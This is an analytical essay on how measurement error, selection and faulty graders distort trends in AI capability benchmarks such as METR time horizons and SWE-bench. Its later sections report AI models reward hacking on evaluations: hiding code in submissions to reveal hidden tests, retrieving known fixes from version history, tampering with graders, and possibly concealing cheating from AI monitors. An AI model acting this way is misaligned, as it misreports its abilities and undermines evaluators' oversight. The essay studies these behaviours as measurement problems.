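Statistical offices have faced this problem for much longer. When they replace a questionnaire or a basket of goods, they try to run the old and new versions side by side for a while. They can then measure the difference between the two and splice the series by shifting the old figures to meet the new ones.

A well-known case is the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that produces the US unemployment rate. In January 1994 the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau introduced a new questionnaire and computer-assisted interviews. Previously, interviewers began by asking what a person had been doing for most of the previous week, and might offer "keeping house" as an answer to someone who seemed to be a homemaker. They could easily fail to count a woman with a few hours of paid work as employed. The new questionnaire asked directly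 about work for pay.

From July 1992 to December 1993, the agencies tried the new procedure on a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month while the official survey continued with the old one. The new procedure gave an unemployment rate about half a percentage point higher. Using that gap to splice the series would have raised all the earlier rates by the same amount.

But the two surveys also used different households and had been set up separately. In the first months of 1994 the agencies therefore swapped the procedures, using the new one in the official survey and the old one in the parallel sample. If m is the effect of the new procedure and s the effect of being in the parallel sample, then

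before the swap: parallel rate − official rate = m + s

after the swap: official rate − parallel rate = m − s

Adding the two differences and halving the result gives m. For example, differences of +0.5 and −0.3 points would mean that the procedure added 0.1 and the sample 0.4. Anne Polivka and Stephen Miller, economists at the Bureau, used data from both periods to estimate that the new procedure had raised the unemployment rate by less than a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from zero. Most of the half-point difference had come from the parallel survey.

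The redesign had a much larger effect on some other series. It lowered the measured number of people working part-time for economic reasons by about a fifth, because interviewers now asked whether they wanted full-time work and were available for it. An offset estimated for one series could not be used to correct another, even though both came from the same interviews.

AI evaluators can give a 2026 test to a 2023 model, provided the model still runs, whereas no one can go back and interview the households of 1985 with the 1994 questionnaire. The old and new tests can therefore overlap for the whole history of the trend instead of a year and a half.

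### What a splice can hide

To splice two series at date v, a statistician adds the difference between them on that date to every earlier value:

spliced value at date t = old value at t + (new value at v − old value at v)

For time horizons, the values are logarithms, so splicing multiplies every old horizon by the same factor. It assumes the old and new tests differ by the same amount at every date. Splicing removes the difference if it is a level error. If the difference has grown over time, splicing leaves the old slope wrong and removes the visible gap that could have revealed the error.

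Suppose true horizons double every 6 months, so they double four times in two years. The old suite increasingly underestimates horizons as models improve, so it records only three doublings, or one every 8 months. The evaluator then introduces an accurate suite, which gives the latest model twice the horizon because it captures the missing doubling. But the evaluator treats this gap as a constant offset and doubles every old estimate. The joined line has no jump, but it shows a doubling every 8 months before the switch and every 6 months after it, so progress appears to speed up when the test changed.

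A comparison at one level of capability can't show whether the difference between two test suites changes with capability. That takes models of widely different capability, run on both suites. GPT-5's horizon on METR's new suite is 1.55 times its horizon on the old one. If METR had compared the suites only on GPT-5 and applied that factor to the original GPT-4, it would have raised GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 8.4. But METR also reran GPT-4, and its horizon on the new suite was 3.5 minutes.

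Combining results from two suites without linking them is no better. GPT-5 came out 877 days after the first GPT-4. Their horizons imply a doubling time of 188 days on the old suite and 148 days on the new one. An analyst who takes GPT-4's horizon from the old publication and GPT-5's from the new one gets 165 days. That isn't the doubling time for any fixed set of tasks, though it looks reasonable because it falls between the other two.

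A statistician who suspects that the old series drifted can spread the gap over the years in a wedge, with no correction at the start and the full correction at the join. In the example this would give the right answer. But if the old suite had always been one doubling too low, the wedge would turn a level error into a trend error. A single overlap doesn't show when the gap arose, so the statistician has to decide.

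### Long chains of links

A ten-year trend will need several links between old and new tests, because tests saturate quickly. METR's second suite appeared ten months after its first, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already called the second suite nearly saturated. The November update added open-ended tasks as well as longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

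The new kinds of work could change the trend as much as the longer tasks do. In one open-ended task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Averaging such tasks with coding tasks would lower the newest scores, and the rate would reflect them correctly only if older models attempted them too. Adding more tasks of the familiar kind would also need care. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking how human time relates to AI difficulty whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks.

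When products are replaced often, price statisticians use chaining. They measure each month's price change with an up-to-date basket and multiply the monthly changes together. This can produce chain drift, an error that builds up even when each monthly change looks reasonable.

Suppose a product that makes up half of people's spending goes on sale at half price, and its share rises to 80% as people stock up. Next month the price returns to normal, but people still have plenty at home, so the share drops to 20%. A common type of index weights each change in the logarithm of the price by the average of the two months' shares:

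- The price cut gets a weight of 65% and lowers the logarithm of the index by 0.45.
- The return to the normal price gets a weight of 50% and raises it by 0.35.

Every price is back where it started, but the index is 10% lower. If this happens every few months, the index keeps falling. A direct comparison of the first month with the last would show no change.

Something similar can happen when evaluators link AI tests through the current record-holder. The record-holder is usually a good model, but it has probably also been a bit lucky on that test. If evaluators set the new test's scale so that the record-holder keeps its old score, its luck raises every later model's score too. Each new link adds another record-holder's luck. If this luck averages 0.2 doublings per link and a new suite arrives every year, the chained trend rises 0.2 doublings a year too fast, and a true doubling time of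 8 months appears as 7.1. Evaluators could avoid most of this error by linking through many models, chosen before anyone sees their scores.

An evaluator can check for chain drift by occasionally skipping the intermediate links and running an old and a new model on the same test. If the direct comparison differs from the chained result, at least one link is wrong. Both models must be within the test's usable range, which is difficult when they're several years apart.

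### Anchors in stitched indices

A capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index links all its benchmarks at once, so nobody chooses a date for a splice. It still relies on models with scores on both old and new benchmarks to make those links. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer because it would do little to connect them. Even so, their 1,324 scores cover only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

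The gaps are systematic, because developers stop reporting old tests once models get nearly everything right, and few people run new tests on old models. The benchmarks' release dates further weaken the link between old and new models. Of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, ten appeared before 2020 and 22 in 2024 or 2025, but only seven in the four years between: MMLU, GSM8K, the hardest level of the MATH test, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonSenseQA 2, ScienceQA and GPQA Diamond. Much of the estimated distance between the GPT-3 generation and today's models probably depends on these seven. Three of them, MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, are also among the six that Zhu flagged as behaving differently for models from different years.

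Two groups of models may each have plenty of scores but be linked by only a few shared benchmarks. If those benchmarks give the wrong distance between the groups, every model in the later group is placed too high or too low by the same amount, which is the single step described earlier. On the public index, where the recent pace is about 14 points a year, a 4-point error in the middle of a four-year window changes the measured rate by 1.5 points a year, or 11%. The same error in the middle of a two-year window changes it by 3 points a year.

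Testing more models within each group doesn't help, because the error is in the link between groups. An analyst who calculates the slope's uncertainty from the scatter of points around the line will also miss the error, because it moves all the later points together and can leave the scatter just as small. Resampling whole benchmarks, particularly the few that link the groups, would give a better idea of the risk.

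The shared benchmarks also have to establish the size of a unit. If all the models that connect two groups have nearly the same capability, they can show how far to shift one scale but not how much to stretch it. The METR link has the same weakness, since two clusters of models determined its slope.

Ho and colleagues think their model somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most of the scores are on the flat lower part of the curve. If these estimates were never updated, the first models to do well would be rated too highly, and the trend would bend upward at its end. Refitting the index as new scores arrive should correct much of this, but the latest points are the most likely to change.

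The mix of benchmarks affects an index even when old and new tests are linked perfectly. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. In practice, researchers write more tests of whatever is currently popular. If a growing share of new benchmarks tests coding, and models are improving fastest at coding, the index will increasingly reflect the rate of progress in coding.

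### Research tasks that OpenAI hands to agents

When people use AI in their own work, they choose the mix of tasks. OpenAI estimates how often agents complete the tasks its researchers delegate to them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), the success rate without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The kinds of task also changed, so the gains could come from better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

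Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove the composition effect, because tasks of similar length can be very different. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and neither success rate changed. If monitoring went from none of the tasks to 39% of them, average success would still rise from 25% to 46%, an increase about as large as the reported gain.

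The real change in the mix was surely less extreme, and it may not have raised average success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's September report on the same subject, says that researchers' use of agents had grown since January for every kind of research work, notably technical help and monitoring runs. That would tend to raise average success. But researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower it. The September report measures the mix by how much text agents processed across tasks of all lengths, so it can't show how the mix changed among tasks of two to four hours.

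Much of the improvement is probably real, since the mix of tasks would have to change a lot to double the success rate. OpenAI could measure how much the change in mix contributed by giving March's models a sample of October's tasks. It could also recalculate October's average using March's share of each kind of task, though this wouldn't account for researchers choosing more suitable tasks within each kind.

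Missing results are another source of selection. The September figures exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those were a fifth of all tasks and 46% of the rest succeeded, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Month-to-month changes in the uncertain share could then look like progress or hide it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these OpenAI figures and data from Google to argue that METR's trend and the AI 2027 scenario greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. Naam estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal ones, and that the internal ones grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply.

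The gap in level is hard to dismiss, but a rate from these data is fragile. A success curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's two bands at their midpoints on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives these horizons:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The same four success rates therefore support estimates of both rapid and very slow progress. The 80% horizons are less trustworthy because they are far shorter than any task in either band. They hardly grow because the October curve is flatter, meaning that success drops less from the shorter band to the longer one. Better models could flatten the curve, but so could researchers learning which long tasks to do themselves instead of giving them to a model. Calculating a growth rate from these data treats the tasks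 as a fixed test, even though people chose the mix and kept changing it.

Anthropic avoids part of this problem by using all of its AI research and development work as the denominator, so researchers can't raise the figure just by delegating only the easy tasks. In the figures that The Rundown AI quotes, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, where leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. But the mix of work can still change. If agents make experiments easier to run, people will run more of them, and a larger part of the total will be work that agents do well.

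### Developers who won't work without AI

METR encountered a stronger kind of selection when it measured how much AI tools speed up programmers. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). A second trial began in August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), while the new recruits took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more).

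For the returning developers, going from 19% slower to 18% faster in less than a year would be a big change. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One told METR that they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

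Random assignment makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it can't bring back tasks that nobody submitted. Suppose half of all tasks are unsuitable for AI and always take 5% less time with it. The rest are suitable, and developers hold back more of them as the tools improve:

| | Time saved on suitable tasks | Suitable tasks held back | True average saving | Measured average saving |
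|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tools | 50% | 60% | 27.5% | 18% |
| Better tools | 70% | 90% | 37.5% | 11% |

In this example, which counts each task equally, the true benefit rises by 10 points, but the developers' choices make the measured benefit fall by 7. METR expects such selection to get worse as AI improves, so it distorts the trend in any series of these trials. METR considers its raw estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up.

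The second trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably drove away more of the people who disliked working without AI. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection, but it can't fully separate their effect from that of the pay cut. The pay cut happened once, between the trials, while expectations could keep rising.

Selection continued after tasks entered the trial. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the finished tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. Time had also become harder to measure, since people often worked on something else while an agent was running.

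A reanalysis on an online forum, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to estimate the effect of the missing tasks and developers. With weights chosen to favour a large benefit, it estimates a 20% speed-up, compared with about 6% in the trial overall. The author stresses that this isn't a best guess, but it shows that plausible selection effects could be larger than the effect METR measured.

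METR has considered going back to fixed tasks, which some developers would do with AI and others without. Repeating the same tasks each year would stop developers from changing the mix. But some developers say they now take on different kinds of work because they have agents, so a list fixed in 2025 would gradually stop resembling their work. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. This would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would make it even harder to recruit those who refuse to work without AI.

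## Automatic graders that overstate success

Automatic graders check something that usually goes with good work and is easier to measure than quality itself. Coding benchmarks use unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. According to OpenAI, each SWE-bench Verified problem has two sets of tests, both hidden from the model. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the model has fixed the issue, and the other checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

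Such a grader can accept wrong work (a false pass) or reject correct work (a false failure). If a model truly solves a share p of the tasks, a wrong answer passes with probability a and a correct answer fails with probability r, then

score = (1 − r) × p + a × (1 − p)

If the grader never fails a correct answer, the formula is the same as the one for memorised answers. A constant rate of false passes therefore makes gains look too small, while a growing rate can make them look too large.

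### Why wrong code passes

Most tests in SWE-bench come from the human programmer who fixed the original issue and wanted to check that one fix, so they can miss mistakes that the programmer never made. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, where the code has to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The tests used only text passwords, so 25 AI-written fixes passed even though they would fail on a numeric one.

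Yu and colleagues used a language model to write stricter tests, some of them designed to catch plausible but wrong fixes that the model had also written. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 19.8% of them. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. These agents were all near the top of one leaderboard, so the result gives little evidence of how the error changed over the years.

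Older estimates don't fill the gap. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75% of all fixes by an early GPT-4 agent were wrong but passed, and another in which 7.8% of passing fixes from three systems were wrong. These figures can't be compared directly because they have different denominators and the studies used different standards of correctness.

There is good reason to expect false passes to become more common, because developers train models by reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, which rewards whatever passes. If the graders used in training miss the same errors as the benchmark's, models can learn to pass with incorrect solutions. In November 2025 METR expected SWE-bench Verified to be quite similar to tasks on which OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models before and after this kind of training and found that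 exploiting a grader carried over to other programming tests, though less often to harder ones.

But better models also make fewer mistakes for a weak test to miss. In *SpecBench* (2026), nearly all models did well on the tests they could see. Weaker models did much worse on hidden tests, but the gap was smaller for stronger models. A trend based on the visible tests would miss most of the improvement on hidden ones, so the false passes here make progress look too slow.

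### METR's comparison with human maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a comparison between an automatic grader and the human reviewers it stands in for. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and decided whether they would merge them. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

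The maintainers didn't know who had written each change. The main analysis used only changes that had passed the tests and counted all others as rejected. In a small extra sample, the grader wrongly rejected a change on only one of 27 issues.

Maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes and accepted 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all. METR treated this as noise in the reviews and divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the automatic grader's scores were still 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' on average (standard error 2.7). The grader's scores also rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster (standard error 5.5).

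The first result is nine times its standard error, while the second is only 1.7 times its standard error and depends much more on the details of the analysis. In the table, a positive yearly gap means that progress looks faster when measured by the grader.

| Analysis | Average gap in points (standard error) | Yearly gap in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
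| Without dividing by 0.68 | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Record-setting models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |

The grader overstates success in every row, but in scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster than the grader's. Restricting the analysis to record-setting models removes GPT-5, whose code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models. A late model with a large gap between the two scores makes the grader's error appear to grow over time, even if the cause is one company's coding style.

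The yearly gap is harder to measure because it depends on differences between early and late models, whereas the average gap uses all five together. If the gap is equally uncertain for every model, then

standard error of the yearly gap = standard error of the average gap / spread of release dates

where the spread is the standard deviation in years. The five models came out within about 15 months, with a spread of 0.45 years. The formula therefore turns an error of 2.7 points into one of 6.0 points a year, close to the 5.5 in the study. Spreading the models over three times as long would cut the error to about two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also has a lot of influence, because it came out eight months before the next model and accounts for almost two-thirds of the squared spread in dates.

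### How dividing by a constant changes the slope

It may seem odd that dividing by 0.68 moves the yearly gap from 15.5 points to 9.6, since the divisor is the same for every model. But dividing by 0.68 makes every difference between the maintainers' scores 47% larger, including the yearly gain. The grader's line stays where it was, because all the human changes pass the tests and its divisor is 1. If G is the grader's yearly gain and M the maintainers' unadjusted one, then

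G − M = 15.5

G − M/0.68 = 9.6

The rate of improvement is 28 points a year according to the grader and 12.5 according to the maintainers, or 18.4 after dividing by 0.68. On a logarithmic scale, that division would have shifted the maintainers' line without changing its slope.

Whether the grader overstates or understates the rate of progress depends on the unit. The maintainers' unadjusted acceptance rate averaged about 21% and rose by 12.5 points a year, or roughly 60% of that average. The grader's scores averaged about 56% and rose by 50% of that average a year. The maintainers' rate therefore rose slightly faster in proportion to its average, but more slowly in log-odds, as in percentage points.

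The adjustment is reasonable if maintainers mistakenly reject good human code and good AI code equally often. But the baseline comes from 47 changes and has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's intervals leave out. The yearly gap would be 7.5 points with a baseline of 61% and 11.3 points with a baseline of 75%.

Converting the results to time horizons doesn't settle whether the grader distorts the rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when the grader scored its work and 8 minutes when the maintainers did, a difference of 2.6 doublings. The interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months shorter under the grader to 2 months longer. SWE-bench tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths for a more precise estimate.

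Whether the whole gap is an error depends on the question. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that models can't write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. Some rejections were for style, but others were for code that didn't solve the issue. When changes counted as successful if the maintainer thought them more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, scores were still roughly half the grader's, with a yearly gap of about 10 points. For forecasting how much code people can merge without further work, the level error is large and well established, while the trend error is plausible but could easily be zero.

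### Models that exploit the scoring

A model can also get a false pass by working around the task, which evaluators call cheating or reward hacking. Examples include finding the hidden answer, tampering with the grader and writing code that works only for the tests.

How an evaluator counts runs in which a model cheats can affect the measurement more than anything else. METR had an AI monitor check 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers judged that 14 of those were cheating. Marking those 14 as failures reduced the estimated horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

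Seven months later, METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests. Its horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

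Between the two models, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months if cheating counts as failure, and about every five weeks if it counts as success. The task suite also changed in between, but that can't explain a difference this large. An evaluator who applies the same rule to both models can still get the trend wrong, because the rule affects more runs as cheating becomes more common.

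Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure means assuming the model couldn't have done the work honestly. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated removes those tasks from the measurement, and for GPT-5.6 Sol they included several of the most informative long tasks.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on which rule is closer to the truth. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, they used AI judges to look for deliberate cheating in 3,810 successful runs. They found that Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 36 of 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that it had passed. Fable 5.1, a later version that cheated much less, failed 12 of those 36 and passed at least 20 without cheating. If Fable 5 was about as capable as its successor, counting all 36 as successes would overstate its ability, but counting them all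 as failures would understate it by more.

Excluding tasks with cheating turns a decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 into an improvement. On the full sample of 70 tasks, the reported success rate fell from 74% to 51%. With those tasks excluded, it rose from 19% to 46%.

### Has cheating become more common?

Luo and colleagues compared successive models on tasks that all the models in a comparison had passed, though some tasks were missing for the newest models. The table shows the share of tasks on which they found deliberate cheating.

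| Test and developer | Earliest model | Middle model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI | GPT-5.1 Codex: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| MCP Atlas, OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 1% | GPT-5.5: 4% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Cheating seemed to be growing fast up to the middle models, but the trend reversed with the newest ones. Most of the rise and fall came from models finding the human fix in the project's version history, which some set-ups leave accessible. Luo and colleagues didn't standardize access to the history or the internet across models, so a change in the set-up may explain part of the drop.

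Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by the coding company Cursor in which 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-bench Pro relied on retrieving the known fix. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access. Adding these restrictions partway through a series would create a downward step in the trend unless evaluators also reran the older models.

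Cheating attempts on hacking tasks show no clear trend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found attempts by every model it tested, but no link between the attempt rate and capability. The rates were 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder, and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates count attempts, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published results.

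Differences in training seem to matter more than the date. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate of reward hacking ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight models on twenty tasks, concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones. It also found that more models tended to cheat on tasks at the edge of what they could solve. Those are also the tasks that determine a time horizon.

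METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol raised the possibility that a lower rate of detected cheating could mean models have become better at hiding it. Evaluators would then count more cheating as success, and the measured trend would be too steep. Fable 5.1's results point to a real reduction in cheating. It failed 13 matched tasks that Fable 5 had passed, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of them. A model that had only learned to hide its cheating should still have passed those tasks. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is weaker, because it passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol while 71 detected cases of cheating disappeared. It may have solved most of the tasks honestly, or the judges may have missed some cheating.

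### Graders that reject correct work

False failures lower the highest score that a model can legitimately reach. They matter little while models are weak, because a model that can't solve a problem fails it whether or not the tests are fair. As models improve, false failures flatten the trend.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

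- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of one particular solution. One set of tests called a function by a name, "get_annotation", that the problem never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full test. If no model could solve them honestly, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months would then be a rise from 90% to 97% of the valid problems. This changes the gain only slightly in points, from 6 to 7.2, but raises it from 0.35 to 1.25 in log-odds, so the apparent slowdown could have occurred because few valid problems were left to solve.

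However, leaks can push scores above the ceiling set by faulty tests, as with the nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved. Flat scores near the top of this benchmark therefore don't show how fast models were improving.

Faulty tasks can also shift the level of a trend without changing its rate. When METR removed seven problematic tasks from its suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by about the same proportion, so the measured progress between the two models hardly changed. But the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result by any model on each task rose by more than half, from about 10 hours to 15 hours 35 minutes. This suggests that the same faults would have distorted the trend once models got that good. METR had looked for faults only in failed runs, which exaggerates these increases.

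SWE-bench Pro has some faults that understate success and others that overstate it. In OpenAI's audit of its 731 public tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% to be broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. Many of these tasks had overly strict tests or left out necessary instructions. Others had tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%.

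Datacurve, the maker of a competing benchmark, used an AI judge to estimate both error rates from 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. VentureBeat reports that the graders accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. With those rates, the score formula gives 22% for a true success rate of 20%, and 62.5% for a true rate of 80%. The score slightly overstates weak models' success and understates that of strong models, so a true gain of 60 points appears as about 40.

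Yet the best reported score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With Datacurve's error rates, even a perfect model would score 76%. Either the 30 tasks were unrepresentative or the best models passed more often than fixed error rates allow. The second explanation fits the cheating that Luo and colleagues and Jain found on this test. If it is correct, false passes had grown faster than false failures and made the late trend too steep.

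## Judging a claim that progress has sped up

Economists have faced a similar question about US labour productivity, the output per hour of work. It grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but only about 1.3% a year over the next decade. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, and Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, concluded that most of this slowdown was real. They accepted that official statistics miss a lot, but not the popular explanation that growth only seemed to slow because the statistics missed the value of smartphones, search engines and free online services.

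The core of the argument is short:

1. Measured growth is true growth plus whatever a changing measurement error adds each year.
2. If measured growth falls, either true growth has fallen or the error is adding less than it used to.
3. The statistics were already missing a lot before 2004, including much of the improvement in computers.
4. Mismeasurement therefore explains the slowdown only if it got worse after 2004, by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

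Byrne and colleagues found no sign that measurement error explained the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004. Their corrections for computers, software and similar products raised growth more before 2004 than after, which made the slowdown slightly larger. Syverson calculated that by 2015, annual output was nearly $3 trillion below where the earlier trend would have put it, far more than the estimated value of free online services to their users.

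The same arithmetic works for AI trends. If g is the true rate of progress and k is what a growing bias adds to it, both in doublings a year, then

change in measured rate = (g₂ − g₁) + (k₂ − k₁)

where 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later periods. A level error adds nothing in either period. A steady trend error adds the same amount in both, so it cancels out as well. For instance, if a bias adds 0.2 doublings a year throughout, a true speed-up from 1.5 to 2.4 doublings a year appears as one from 1.7 to 2.6. To create a false acceleration, a bias has to grow faster in the later period than in the earlier one.

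In AI, though, an error that was there all along can still make progress appear to speed up, because some defects of a fixed test start to matter only when models can do its harder tasks. A sceptic who blames an old defect for a new acceleration therefore needs some estimate of how much its effect has grown. A growing effect can also hide an acceleration, since tight token limits and tests that reject correct work often hold back the newest models most.

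### How much the bias would have to grow

Suppose horizons really double every 7 months but appear to double every 4. Over 18 months, that is 4.5 measured doublings against 2.6 true ones. The bias has to supply the other 1.9 doublings, so it must grow by a factor of about 3.8. In general,

required growth in the bias = 2^(W/measured doubling time − W/true doubling time)

where W is the length of the window.

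| Window | Measured doublings | True doublings | Required growth in the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 times |
| 18 months | 4.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 times |
| 36 months | 9.0 | 5.1 | 14.5 times |

A growing bias is therefore an easy way to explain a speed-up claimed from six months of data, but it is hard to explain one claimed from three years that way. These figures show how much the bias must grow over the period, so if measured horizons were already twice their true length at the start of the 18 months, they would have to be 7.6 times their true length at the end.

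The table assumes that the bias grows steadily. A sudden step can be smaller and have the same effect, because it lifts all the later models by the full amount. By the step formula given earlier, a single 2.4-fold jump in the middle of the 18 months would be enough.

The errors that evaluators have found in METR's measure are mostly smaller than that:

| Possible error in the newest horizons | How much too long |
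|---|---|
| The regularisation mistake, since corrected | up to 1.25 times |
| Noise in the task lengths (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.6 times, perhaps up to 2.5 |
| Reliance on METR's public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.7 times |
| Counting cheating as success (GPT-5.6 Sol) | at least 24 times |

Most of these fall well short of 3.8, and they can't simply be multiplied together because several involve the same few long tasks. The noise in the task lengths accounts for 0.65 doublings. Subtracting that from 4.5 leaves 3.85 doublings in 18 months, or one every 4.7 months, which is still much faster than one every 7 months.

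The missing human timings for long tasks threaten the claim of a speed-up more than anything in the first three rows. If the long tasks also take people half as long as METR recorded, the measured growth shrinks by another doubling and the doubling time becomes 6.3 months, which removes most of the acceleration. Nobody has shown that METR's times for the long tasks are too long by that much, or too long at all, but the data needed to rule it out are missing.

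Counting cheating as success could easily account for an entire apparent speed-up. But when METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon still doubled about every three and a half months between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, so this acceleration doesn't depend on counting cheating as success.

Noise alone can also make progress seem to speed up. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months in 2024, based on only six data points. If six models are spread over a year and each has a random error of half a doubling, the standard error of the slope is roughly 0.7 doublings a year. The difference between a 7-month and a 4-month doubling time is 1.3 doublings a year, which is less than two standard errors. The post called that estimate speculative. Using more models, the post put the doubling time at about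 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

### Epoch AI's test of four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures. The first two were its own capability index and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index of mathematical ability built from results on individual questions in several tests and competitions. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems.

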